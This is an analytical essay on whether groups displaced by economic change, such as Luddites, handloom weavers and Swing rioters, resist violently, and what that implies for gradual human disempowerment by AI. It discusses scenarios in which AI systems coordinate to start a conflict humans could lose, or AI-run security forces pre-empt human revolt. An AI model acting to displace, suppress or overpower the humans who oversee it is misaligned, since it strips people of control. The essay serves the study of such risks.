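# Do groups displaced by economic change resist violently, and what would that mean for gradual disempowerment by AI?

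## What is claimed about past economic transitions, and why does it bear on AI?

An economic transition is a lasting change in what produces wealth, such as the move from farming to industry. It makes some sources of income, status and power more valuable and others less. People who share a source that is losing value form a displaced group, such as handloom weavers after power looms arrived or landlords once factories earned more than farmland. Some of these groups fought the change, a few with armies, and others gave way. Writers on AI discuss this history because AI systems may come to do most of the work that people now do, which would make most of humanity a displaced group.

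One argument from history is that groups that lose out to a new economy mostly accept it, that those that fight achieve little, and that people who lose out to AI would behave the same way. Its main example is the decline of the European aristocracy. No single author states the whole argument, which combines claims from an essay, the discussion under it and several later pieces.

### The example of the aristocracy

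In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, published by January 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that owning capital would not keep humans in charge if they stopped working and lived off the returns. He compares them to aristocrats, who held most of the capital, chiefly land, and controlled politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Industry needed enormous investment, so aristocrats should have been the ones to profit. Yet within one or two centuries they had become a minor or irrelevant force, violently in many countries and peacefully in many others. The introductory history *Aristocracy* gives a similar timescale, with their centuries-old dominance crumbling over the last two hundred years.

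Most of Millidge's essay concerns why ownership failed to protect the owners. Wealth moved into new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, which landowners understood poorly. They could not buy a share of every new venture, and the people who ran the ventures knew far more than the people who financed them. Newcomers therefore captured some of the gains, and the effect compounded. Suppose that in each round of growth the new capital far exceeds the old, and that newcomers capture a fraction *l* of it. After *n* rounds the original owners hold a share of about (1 − *l*)^*n*. If newcomers capture 1 per cent each round, the original owners' share halves in about 69 rounds. Millidge thinks that established owners have probably captured less than half of new value. If newcomers capture 50 per cent each round, the original owners' share falls below 1 per cent in seven rounds.

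This reasoning does not depend on whether the aristocrats were displaced peacefully. Millidge gives that point one sentence and names no country as an example or counterexample. He assumes peace in his forecast for AI, but warns that AI systems able to coordinate with each other might start a conflict that humans could lose.

Matthew Barnett, another writer on the economics of AI, offered a reason for the peace in a comment on the essay. He wrote that aristocrats could in theory have tried to halt industrialisation, and might have stayed dominant for several more decades if they had. But they were individuals, not a single body with a common interest in keeping others out of power. Many of them probably did well out of industrial reform, and some became industrialists. Barnett, who thinks a peaceful loss of human power need not be a bad thing, expects people facing AI to make similar personal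 choices. He gave no figures for how many aristocrats became industrialists, and his explanation works only where individual members of a losing group can profit from the change that ruins the group.

Other readers criticised the example for opposite reasons. One pointed to the French royals, the Native American chiefs, the Ottoman caliphate, the Spanish empire and the Qing dynasty in China. This reader argued that industrialisation typically led to conquest, land reform, communism, fascism or democracy, and that people notice the royals who survived and forget the rest. Another thought that Millidge had overstated the loss, because the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average.

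Another reply disputed that second objection, arguing that the rich heirs people have in mind are mostly British peers, who were never numerous. There were 168 English and 154 Scottish peers at the union of 1707. The nobility of eighteenth-century Europe, by figures the commenter took from Wikipedia, numbered perhaps 3 to 4 million people, or about 2 per cent of the population. The commenter wanted a chart showing how many of them died violently, lost their land to the state, sold up and failed in business, kept land that was no longer profitable, or became successful modern landlords. A proper test of the aristocratic example would need something like that chart. The British case, in which the peers lost their political dominance but kept their titles and much of their money, is not a substitute for evidence from the rest of Europe.

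### Gradual disempowerment

The fate of the nobility matters to AI researchers because of a scenario described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). In this scenario, humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI replaces them in many small steps, without the sudden seizure of control that most accounts of AI catastrophe involve.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people tolerably well partly because people control them deliberately, through voting and choosing what to buy, but mostly because institutions depend on people. Firms need workers and customers. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs people to staff the police. This dependence gives ordinary people leverage, because they can withhold or threaten something that others need. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states that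 live on oil revenue have less reason to listen to their citizens. If AI supplied the labour, the tax base and the security forces, every state could come to resemble those. This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies that kept humans in charge of decisions would lose business to companies that did not, and governments would face similar pressure from rival governments.

The authors distinguish relative from absolute loss. A relative loss is a smaller share of wealth or power. People might live well on dividends or state payments while their share of economic decisions shrank towards nothing, and elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws. An absolute loss leaves people worse off than before. For example, AI-run businesses might outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until people struggled to meet basic needs in an economy that looked rich. *How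 Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls such a loss permanent only if the surviving humans have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it.

The aristocratic example is evidence only about relative loss. Millidge remarks that a minor rich person with a country house today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago. Aristocrats put up with a falling share while their comforts increased, but that tells us little about what people would do if they could no longer afford food. Even relative loss can follow violence. Kulveit and colleagues give a cultural example of relative loss, the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose art and networks now flourish while they remain marginal within modern states. That is a fair description of their present position, which followed conquest.

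The paper discusses revolt only briefly. It describes revolution as the population's last resort throughout history and argues that AI-equipped security forces could remove that option by predicting unrest and stopping it early. It cites Millidge for his argument about capital and does not claim that losing groups are docile. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, nevertheless objects that accounts of this kind show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks disempowerment is unlikely to happen smoothly, at least without attempts at significant revolt, and cites the English machine-breakers of the 1810s and 1830s, though he concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived.

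### Three claims that can come apart

Jedlička's concession shows why the three claims in the popular reading of history need to be assessed separately. Each could be true while the others are false. People may revolt and fail, in which case a critic who predicts revolt and a pessimist who predicts disempowerment are both right.

The acceptance claim is that displaced groups mostly accept their decline without large-scale violence, whether or not they get something in return. This outcome is called accommodation. Barnett's comment supports the claim and Jedlička disputes it.

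The futility claim is that resistance, where it happens, changes little. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* makes this claim most directly, predicting a backlash that is "noisy, full of drama and ultimately fruitless". The article finds very few cases in which workers, a union or a guild entirely blocked a new technology in the long run. Barnett went further in a later essay with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil for the company Mechanize, which likened humanity to a stream running down into a valley and argued that attempts to steer will only delay its arrival. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, answered that this denies human agency altogether and ignores the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together. *Water Above the Ocean* accepts most of the determinism but presents it as alarming, because citizens whose labour the government no longer needs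 would have to trust in the kindness of rulers.

Whether resistance succeeded depends largely on the standard used, and "entirely block, in the long run" is a very hard standard to meet. A weaver who kept his trade for another twenty years would not have called resistance fruitless, nor would a landowner who was paid for his land or a union that failed to keep out a machine but won a pension. Delay, payment and better terms should therefore be recorded as separate outcomes.

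The claim about AI is that people it displaces would behave as earlier displaced groups did. Transformer gives reasons to doubt its own conclusion. Losers from earlier inventions were a minority, and far more people gained from cheap cloth than lost a craft. AI threatens lawyers, doctors, accountants and writers, who are a larger share of the population than skilled textile workers were and have more influence in politics and the media. One reader of the article added that a displaced scribe could use his intellectual abilities elsewhere, whereas AI competes with the abilities themselves. These differences may not all affect resistance in the same way. Influential losers can resist more effectively while they still have influence, but in the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues they gradually lose it.

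### Degrees of violence, and who begins it

Asking whether a group "resisted violently" is too coarse, because it puts burning a barn in the same category as a civil war. The forms of conflict fall roughly on a scale.

| Step | What happens | Where evidence tends to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | People send warnings to owners or officials but do not act on them | Private papers, police files |
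| Property damage | People break machines or burn crops and buildings | Court records, claims for damages |
| Riot | A crowd clashes with owners, police or troops, for hours or days | Newspapers, trials |
| Rebellion | An organised group takes up arms against the authorities | Military and state archives |
| Civil war | Organised forces, usually including the government's, fight sustained campaigns inside one country | Almost everywhere, including conflict datasets |

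Violent resistance means organised destruction of property or harm to people, meant to stop or reverse a loss. Threats, strikes, petitions and lawsuits do not count. If a few members of a group smash machines while the rest find other work, there has been some violent resistance, but the overall outcome is still accommodation.

Researchers have firm numerical rules for the top of the scale. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counts a conflict as active in any year in which fighting between two particular opponents kills at least 25 people. The lower steps have no agreed threshold, and the kind of violence is worth recording as well as its size. Sabotage by a few aggrieved workers and a wage dispute that ends in shooting may do equal damage but have quite different causes. In *The politics of collective violence*, the sociologist Charles Tilly sorted violence by kind, with separate chapters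 on scattered attacks, broken negotiations and coordinated destruction.

The scale also leaves out who started the violence. It can come from the losing group, the rising group or the state, and only violence by the losers is evidence against the acceptance claim. The objections to Millidge's example don't make this distinction. French revolutionaries executed their king, but that doesn't show that aristocrats took up arms to defend their position. Native American peoples faced settlers and armies that wanted their land, and when they fought, they were often responding to an attack. These cases are strong evidence against the idea that transitions are peaceful, but much weaker evidence against the idea that losers tend to submit. The commenter who listed the fallen dynasties also admitted that war and violent death were normal for royal families before industrialisation, so industrialisation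 did not cause all of that bloodshed.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) similarly separates armed conflict from one-sided violence, in which a government or an organised group uses armed force against civilians. A historian who looked only at its list of armed conflicts could miss a massacre of people who never fought back and mistake their decline for a peaceful one.

### Why famous cases mislead

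Anyone can support either view of the past by choosing examples. Jedlička bases his expectation of revolt on what he calls a "cursory review" of precedents, and those precedents are the famous riots. Famous cases are a poor sample because violence is part of what made them famous. Soldiers, trials and hangings leave far more records than a trade that dwindles as its members grow old. Suppose that ten of a hundred displaced groups fought, and that history books cover nine of those ten but only nine of the ninety that declined quietly. A reader of those books would conclude that half of all displaced groups turn to violence, when only one in ten did.

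The error can run the other way. Successful families write memoirs and open their houses to visitors, while families that lost everything in a revolution drop out of view. This is the complaint about British peers. Weak groups also often hide what they do. The political scientist James Scott, who lived among rice farmers in Malaysia, described villagers who were respectful to their landlords in public but stole rice and worked slowly in private. When someone broke machinery, the neighbours told the police they knew nothing. A historian relying on the landlords' letters might have concluded that the villagers were content.

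Datasets also miss some violence. UCDP includes only formally organised opposition, not spontaneous violence, so it would leave out most machine-breaking. It also applies its threshold of 25 deaths to each pair of opponents separately. If a government fights two rebel groups and 20 people die in each conflict, UCDP records neither.

The bias is worse for the futility claim, because a survey of major past economic changes leaves out the changes that somebody prevented. If a group stops a new technology early enough, no transition follows, and nobody later counts that group among the displaced.

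The apparent extent of violence also depends on whether one counts groups or individuals. Transformer puts the number of active Luddites in the low thousands at most, when British textiles employed as many as a million people. English textile workers count as violent if the unit is the group, even though well under one in a hundred individuals took part. However, many of that million worked in branches of the trade that no machine yet threatened, and some who stayed at home surely sheltered those who took part. A fair comparison would start with a list of groups that lost something, whether or not they fought, and would record how many members of each took part, how far they escalated and who struck first.

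## Why would a losing group fight, and why would it give way?

Even a complete list of displaced groups would not explain why some fought and others did not. Fighting leaves less to share. Weavers and a mill owner who fight over a mill may burn it down, and both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division the fight was going to produce. Political scientists who study war have explained in detail why people fail to reach such agreements, and much of their reasoning also applies to conflicts inside a country.

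### Why a deal usually exists

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes two people dividing $100. If they agree on a split, each keeps their share. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

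In general, let *p* be one side's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be what that side and its opponent would lose by fighting, whoever wins, as fractions of the prize's value. The first side prefers any share above *p* − *a* to fighting, and its opponent prefers any deal that gives the first side less than *p* + *b*. The range of deals that both prefer to fighting is therefore *a* + *b* wide, so the more the two sides would lose by fighting, the more room they have for agreement.

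A group with little chance of winning and much to lose will accept almost any offer, because *p* − *a* is close to zero or negative. Its submission therefore doesn't show that it got a fair deal or was content.

Fearon argues that rivals for a prize that seems indivisible, such as a throne, can usually still reach a deal by adding money or concessions on other matters. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that even if the prize can't be divided, the rivals could avoid the losses of war by drawing lots, with each side's odds equal to its chance of winning a war. They don't draw lots because the loser could refuse to accept the result.

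Rivals may also fight because they misjudge each other. If both people in Fearon's example feel certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. They could tell each other what they know, but each gains by exaggerating, so neither believes the other. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost sure that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about its own army than Russia did, but could not prove its strength without revealing its plans. Displaced workers who send threatening letters have a similar problem. Such letters are easy to write even for people who would never act on them, so the workers may have to do something riskier before the authorities take them seriously.

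Misjudgement explains first clashes better than long wars. Powell points out that the two sides learn each other's strength by fighting, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Fearon's *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* argues that in many wars the leaders hardly bargain at all, in some cases because nobody could enforce the deals that both sides would prefer to fighting.

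### Promises that a rising group cannot keep

A declining group may prefer to fight now if the rising group cannot bind itself to honour today's bargain once it is stronger. This commitment problem can prevent a deal that both sides want.

In a simple example, landowners who still command most of the army and a growing class of manufacturers disagree over how to divide two periods of income, each worth 1. A fight today decides who gets the income from both periods, and any fight destroys a fifth of the income being fought over. The landowners have a 0.8 chance of winning today, so they expect 0.8 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.28 from fighting now.

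To keep the peace, the manufacturers can give up at most all of today's income, which is worth 1. Tomorrow they will set the terms and offer the landowners only what the landowners could get by fighting then. If the landowners' chance of winning has dropped to 0.2, that offer will be worth 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.16.

| Landowners' position tomorrow | Value of fighting today | Most that peace can offer | Result |
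|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning falls to 0.2 | 1.28 | 1 + 0.16 = 1.16 | They fight |
| Chance of winning falls to 0.6 | 1.28 | 1 + 0.48 = 1.48 | A deal exists |
| Chance falls to 0.2, with a guaranteed payment of 0.3 | 1.28 | 1 + 0.30 = 1.30 | A deal exists |

The manufacturers would be willing to pay the 0.3, because they would keep 0.7 of tomorrow's income, whereas a fight today would bring them only 0.2 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.32. But without a guarantee, nobody can make them pay once they are stronger.

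The landowners' chance of winning can fall considerably without causing a war, since peace is possible as long as that chance is at least 0.35 tomorrow. Even a fall to 0.2 would not start a war if fighting destroyed 30 per cent of the income, because fighting would then bring the landowners 1.12, while peace could bring them up to 1.14. The result also depends on who sets tomorrow's terms. Suppose the chance falls to 0.2 but fighting destroys only the original share of the income. The landowners would still fight today if the two sides shared equally what they saved by not fighting, because that would give the landowners only 0.26 tomorrow. They would keep the peace if they could set the terms themselves and get 0.36.

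Fearon argues that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. He stresses that it need not expect an attack or think its rival wicked. German leaders in 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, at the expense of their Austrian ally. A Russian promise to hold back would have been worthless, because Austria would have had to accept whatever a stronger Russia did.

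States have no court above them, whereas a displaced group inside a country usually has one. A court can make a company pay the pensions it promised to redundant workers, but it offers much less protection against a group that is about to control parliament and can then change the law.

*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) found the same mechanism in existing models of coups, revolutions, civil wars and wars between states. In one of these models, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a rich elite and a poor majority compete for control of the state. When the poor govern and a slump makes a coup feasible, they would like to buy off the rich with low taxes. One year of low taxes is not enough, and the poor cannot credibly promise more, because the threat of a coup disappears when the economy recovers. The rich foresee this and seize power during the slump. Rich rulers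 who face a revolution have the same problem, because the poor know that a promise to share wealth will lapse once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote is more convincing, because it lets them set taxes in later years.

### Sudden and gradual decline

These models all involve a large and rapid shift of power. According to Powell, no peaceful bargain can hold if the increase, from one period to the next, in what the rising group could secure by force exceeds the bargaining surplus. The surplus is whatever remains to be divided once each side has received what it could secure by force today. For sides that care about the future almost as much as the present, the condition becomes Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the fall in the declining side's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction that a fight destroys. If a fight destroys a fifth, a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough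 to rule out a peaceful bargain. The landowners in the two-period example could tolerate a fall of 45 points because the manufacturers could hand over half of everything in dispute on the first day. In a longer dispute, what can be handed over in one day is a much smaller part of the whole.

This suggests that slow decline is peaceful, and Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, describes a case in which it is. Two states bargain over territory, and whoever holds more territory is more likely to win a war. The weaker state knows that one concession will lead to others. But if each small transfer changes the odds only slightly, the stronger state can always ask for little enough that the weaker one prefers to give way. Fearon calls this "salami tactics". Where territory matters greatly to the odds and the division is already unequal, the larger state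 gradually absorbs the smaller, which at some point would rather disappear without a war than lose one as well. The smaller state consents at every step and ends with nothing, and gradual disempowerment by AI might follow a similar sequence.

Krainin (2015) showed that a slow decline can still cause a war if it continues for long enough. Suppose the dispute between the landowners and manufacturers lasts twenty periods instead of two, and the landowners' chance of winning starts at 0.8 and falls by only 0.1 each period. The landowners fight at once, because fighting is worth 0.8 × 20 × 0.8 = 12.8 to them and peace is worth at most 8. Peace can give them no more than the whole income of the first eight periods, because from the ninth period they have no chance of winning and the manufacturers don't have to offer them anything.

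The two results differ in whether the parties control how fast power shifts. In Fearon's model, power shifts only when one state concedes territory, so the stronger state can limit its demands. In the twenty-period example, power shifts regardless of what anyone agrees to. Economic decline is mostly like the second case, since factories keep growing while landlords and manufacturers negotiate. Political decline can be like the first, when a ruling class gives up seats or offices one at a time. Powell adds that bargaining over territory can still fail when a small concession, such as a mountain pass, causes a large jump in power. Within a country, conceding control of the army might have the same effect.

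Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state does not limit its future strength, as states do when they accept demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes. Manufacturers could similarly offer landowners a veto in parliament or shares in the new industries. They would have to act together to do so, and a veto would help only if they could not later abolish it.

*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, summarises a different objection by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. They argue that if everyone can see a state investing in weapons, its rival will threaten war before the weapons are ready, so the state will not invest. Only hidden or uncertain shifts of power therefore cause wars. The objection is strong where one government decides to arm, but weaker for an economic transition, which thousands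 of separate investors bring about without intending to overthrow anyone.

### Losing income and losing power

A ruling class that foresees its decline may try to stop the new economy from growing. *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites block change when it threatens their power, not merely their income. Landowners who lose rents but still govern can tax the new factories to compensate themselves, so they have reason to let the factories grow. Landowners who expect to lose office as well have reason to resist, because they face a commitment problem in which the next government can cancel any compensation they were promised.

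In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), the same two economists add that rulers are most likely to block new technology when they face little competition but the change would weaken their hold on power. Rulers with strong rivals seldom block it, because they risk losing office if they hold back growth, and deeply entrenched rulers have no need to. Powell describes a related result by the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, in which elected leaders reject investments that would benefit the whole country when those investments would reduce the leaders' chances of re-election.

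The argument applies only to people who have power to lose, so it doesn't explain violence by weavers who never had a vote. Those with power can also block change without violence, for example when a government refuses to license a railway company.

*Inequality and Democratization* (2014), by the political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels, argues that rising groups push hardest for political change, not the poor or the declining landlords. In their account, economic growth creates newly wealthy groups with no say in government, who fear that the old elite will use the state to take what they have earned. In the bargaining model, a group is dissatisfied when it could get more by fighting than it has now. If newly wealthy manufacturers have a 0.6 chance of winning and a fight destroys a fifth of what is at stake, they can expect 0.48 of it from fighting. They have a strong reason to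 fight if they hold a tenth of the political power but none if they hold half, so the old elite can remove the danger by sharing power in time.

A close vote in the British House of Commons allows a partial test of what makes an elite share power. In March 1831 a bill to redistribute seats and widen the franchise passed its second reading by 302 votes to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck compared how members voted with the violent unrest, peaceful agitation and petitioning in the areas they represented, and what each stood to gain or lose from the bill. Petitions and public meetings influenced members more than fear of violence did. Unrest in towns had some influence, but unrest in the countryside had none. They estimate that the bill would have failed without these pressures, although with a majority of one even a weak influence could be decisive.

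This is better explained by new interests demanding a voice than by landlords yielding to the threat of revolution. But violence also helped indirectly, since an earlier study by the same two economists found that constituencies close to rural riots were more likely to elect reformers at the next general election. The prime minister, Charles Grey, had also told the House of Lords that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

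### Why individuals join in or stay at home

The bargaining model treats a group as one person, but real groups have leaders whose interests may differ from their followers'. In another of Powell's models, the faction governing a state rejects a settlement that would be better for the state as a whole, because winning a war would improve the faction's chances of staying in office. Similarly, if a displaced group's leaders would lose their position under any settlement, they could take their followers into a fight that most of the followers would be better off avoiding.

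Followers have their own reasons for staying at home, as Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose saving a trade is worth £10 to each of 10,000 weavers, and one more protester raises the chance of success by one in 10,000. A weaver's expected gain from joining is a tenth of a penny, and he risks being hanged. He benefits from a successful protest even if he stays at home, so each weaver waits for the others. Small groups suffer less from this free-riding because each member's effort makes a visible difference. Large groups can overcome it by rewarding those who join or punishing those who don't, for instance by refusing to work with them. Olson's argument supports Matthew Barnett's explanation that the aristocrats were passive because they were individuals without a common plan. It applies less to machine-breaking, which needs only a few people.

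Whether people rebel also depends on what they would give up by doing so, which economists call the opportunity cost. For most people it is a wage. Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2008), in *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals*, added conflict to a standard model of trade. In their model, a boom in industries that use a lot of labour reduces conflict, while a boom in industries that use a lot of capital increases it. As they explained in a 2004 draft, the first kind of boom raises wages, which makes rebellion and crime less attractive. The second kind creates more wealth to seize without raising what a worker loses by leaving his job to seize it. This holds if conflict depends more heavily on labour than the rest of the economy does, which is plausible for riots and peasant armies but less so for a modern air force. The model implies that machines that replace workers can make a country both richer and more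 violent.

People in a declining trade can more easily leave than fight if they have an exit option, meaning another livelihood or place they can realistically move to. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman argued that leaving often weakens complaint, which he called voice. He had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service were the most likely to have forced the railways to improve, but they switched to lorries. A declining trade may lose its best organisers in the same way, as the young and able leave for the city. Those who remain are angrier on average, but there are fewer of them and they are less able to act together.

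### Expectations, hope and uncertainty

This reasoning leaves out anger, which Ted Gurr made central in *Why Men Rebel* (1970). He traced political violence to relative deprivation, the gap between what people believe they are entitled to and what they think they can get and keep. This differs from relative loss, because a group whose share is growing can still feel deprived if its expectations grow faster. For most displaced groups, though, expectations stay the same while prospects collapse, and a craftsman brought up to expect independence may resent factory work even at a higher wage. Gurr thought violence also depended on whether people considered it justified and useful, and on how much force the government had. His theory can explain why some groups fight when their chances are poor, which is hard to explain by wages and odds alone.

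Anger may also arrive late. In a 1973 essay, Hirschman compared a developing economy to a two-lane tunnel where all traffic has stopped. When the other lane starts to move, the drivers still stuck feel better, because they expect their turn is next. If it doesn't come, they become furious and may cross into the other lane. People can tolerate others' gains for years because they expect to gain too, and then turn against the whole system when they don't. Hirschman expected less patience where the people getting ahead belonged to a different ethnic or religious group, because their success is then weak evidence that others will advance.

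Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik (1991) reached almost the opposite conclusion about uncertainty: not knowing who will gain can lead voters to reject a reform that a majority would want to keep once it passed. Suppose a reform will make 55 of 100 voters richer by 5 each and the other 45 poorer by 2 each. Only 45 of the winners know in advance that they will gain. The remaining 55 voters know that ten of them will gain and 45 will lose, but not which, so each expects an average loss of about 0.7, and together they vote the reform down.

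Hirschman's drivers expect to share in the gains, while these voters think they probably won't. People like the drivers should therefore resist late and people like the voters early, so the timing of protest is some evidence of what people expected.

### Predictions to test against the record

These explanations are compatible in places, but they imply different patterns in the historical record:

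- Declining groups fight while they are still strong and expect to be much weaker, not after they have lost most of their power.
- A guarantee that the rising group cannot withdraw, such as payment in advance, prevents more violence than an equally generous promise.
- Elites fight harder over the loss of power than over the loss of income.
- If Ansell and Samuels are right, rising groups without political representation start more of the conflicts than declining groups do.
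- Violence is more common where the change lowers wages and workers have no other livelihood or place to go to.
- Small groups whose members know each other resist more readily than large scattered ones that lose as much per head.
- If Gurr is right, groups that fall furthest below what they expected fight more than groups that are merely poor, even when they are unlikely to win.

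## Did workers and towns that lost their living rebel?

English textile workers of the early nineteenth century are the standard example of people who fought a new technology. The Luddites broke machines, while the far more numerous handloom weavers mostly sent petitions. This contrast is a useful test because both groups worked in the same industry, under the same government and often in the same counties.

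### The Luddites, 1811 to 1816

The movement began in March 1811 among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on hand-operated frames. They objected to employers who cut piece rates, hired people without an apprenticeship, or used wide frames to make cheap stockings cut from flat cloth. They did not object to the stocking frame itself, which was more than two hundred years old. Bands of men broke the offending employers' frames at night, often sparing those of employers who paid the accepted rate. They signed their letters as Ned Ludd, an imaginary leader. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such tactics "collective bargaining by riot". Trade unions were illegal, so workers had few other ways to pressure employers.

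In Yorkshire, workers objected to the machines themselves. The croppers, a few thousand skilled and well-paid men, trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, and a shearing frame could do the same work with far less labour. The croppers had relied on old laws against such machinery until Parliament repealed them in 1809. In Lancashire, crowds attacked factories that used power looms in the spring of 1812, when bread was very expensive and the war with Napoleon had closed export markets.

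Most of the violence was against property. The knitters destroyed about 1,000 of the region's roughly 25,000 frames in the first year. The croppers went further. In April 1812 more than a hundred of them attacked a fortified mill, whose defenders mortally wounded two attackers. Later that month, gunmen killed the owner of another mill.

The knitters won higher wages at first. Frame-breaking in the Midlands died down in February 1812, and the historian E. P. Thompson gave several reasons in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963). Most employers had agreed to pay better rates, and wages had risen by as much as two shillings a week. Several thousand troops had also arrived, and Parliament was debating a bill to make frame-breaking a capital crime. The bill became law in March, replacing a penalty of up to 14 years' transportation. The knitters then asked Parliament to regulate their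 trade, but the House of Lords rejected their bill that summer, and the wage gains did not last.

By the summer of 1812 the government had about 12,000 troops in the affected counties, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808 to fight the French. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men, mostly for murder, robbery or the attack on the mill, not for breaking frames. Smaller outbreaks continued in the Midlands until 1816, when raiders wrecked more than 50 lace machines in Loughborough. The owner moved his business to Devon, and the town lost the jobs.

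The croppers lost their trade. In 1817 they told Parliament that the number of machine-driven shears in Yorkshire had risen from about 100 in 1806 to more than 1,400, and that only 763 of 3,378 croppers had full-time work. Their defeat fits the futility claim better than the knitters' experience. The knitters won better pay for a time from employers who still needed them, whereas the croppers wanted their employers to give up a machine that made most croppers unnecessary.

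### The handloom weavers

Weaving cotton at home became a mass occupation after spinning machines made yarn cheap. By the usual estimates, Britain had about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in the 1820s and about 40,000 by 1850. Their weekly earnings fell from well over 20 shillings around 1800 to about 6 shillings by 1830. Food became cheaper after the Napoleonic Wars, but not by nearly enough to make up for the lost earnings.

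Weavers' pay had already dropped steeply by 1813, when Britain had only about 2,400 power looms, so the power loom did not start the decline. Weavers had very little leverage because plain weaving was easy to learn. Newcomers kept entering the trade even as pay fell, and a weaver who refused a low rate lost the work to a neighbour. Power looms then made matters worse as their number grew to about 55,000 by 1829 and 250,000 by 1850.

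The weavers mostly appealed to Parliament. In 1807 about 130,000 people signed a petition for a legal minimum wage. The Commons rejected the proposal in 1808, and when thousands of weavers gathered in Manchester to protest, troops killed one of them. In 1812 weavers in Glasgow went to court under an old law that let magistrates fix wages. They won, but the employers refused to pay, and weavers across Scotland stopped work. The authorities jailed the strike leaders, and in 1813 Parliament repealed the law.

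Further petitions in the 1830s led to a Commons committee that favoured regulating wages, a bill that the House voted down, and a royal commission that studied the trade for several years. The commissioners advised weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it. Parliament offered the weavers no compensation.

Weavers sometimes fought. In April 1826, after a financial crash had put much of east Lancashire out of work, crowds destroyed more than 1,000 power looms in a few days, and soldiers killed several people. Weavers also made up much of the crowd at a peaceful meeting for political reform in Manchester in 1819, where cavalry killed more than a dozen people. Many later joined the Chartists, who campaigned for the vote. But the attacks on looms were brief, given how many weavers there were and that their decline lasted forty years. The timing of the attacks suggests that sudden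 unemployment provoked violence more than poverty did, since weavers were just as poor in the 1830s but petitioned instead.

Historians disagree about why the weavers did not revolt. Duncan Bythell, in *The Handloom Weavers* (1969), argued that most of them left the trade fairly quickly once the power loom spread, because Lancashire's factories and growing towns offered other work. Thompson described communities that sank into destitution while one government after another refused their appeals. Each account fits some of the weavers. Factories readily hired young people but seldom older men, many of whom kept weaving by hand for the rest of their lives. The lack of a revolt doesn't show which account is right, because such a weak group had reason to submit whether or not its members could find other work.

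### The Swing riots

Farm labourers in southern and eastern England rebelled on a larger scale, and the surviving records are detailed enough for statistical analysis. The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and took their name from "Captain Swing", the mythical author of threatening letters to farmers and clergymen. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) count more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties between 1830 and 1832, including arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

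Threshing separates grain from its husks. Labourers had done it by hand in winter, when there was little other work, and earned up to half of their winter income from it. A horse-driven machine raised each worker's output about fivefold and a water-driven one about tenfold. The machines created no skilled jobs for the men they replaced, because horses, women and boys could run them. In 1834 winter unemployment was 7.6 per cent where the machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere, while summer unemployment was no different.

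Caprettini and Voth located the machines from advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, such as notices of farms for sale, and from official surveys of agriculture. Across the 9,674 parishes they compared, the probability of a riot was 26.1 per cent in parishes with a recorded machine, almost twice the 13.6 per cent in the rest, but nearly three-quarters of the parishes with machines had no riot. After allowing for population density, the share of farm workers and the distance from the first riots, each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots.

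This comparison could mislead. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Some other factor may also have encouraged both machines and riots. And the advertisements missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes appear in the advertisements.

Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to estimate the machines' effect on riots. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Clay made a parish less likely to have machines, but should not by itself have affected whether labourers rioted. A parish entirely on heavy soil had on average 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with none. If soil influenced riots only through machines, each machine caused about 6.4 riots (0.218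 ÷ 0.034). The estimate is 6.6 when comparing parishes within the same region. In support of the method, they found that parishes with heavy soil had about as many riots as other parishes before 1830, spent about as much on poor relief, and had a similar mix of occupations.

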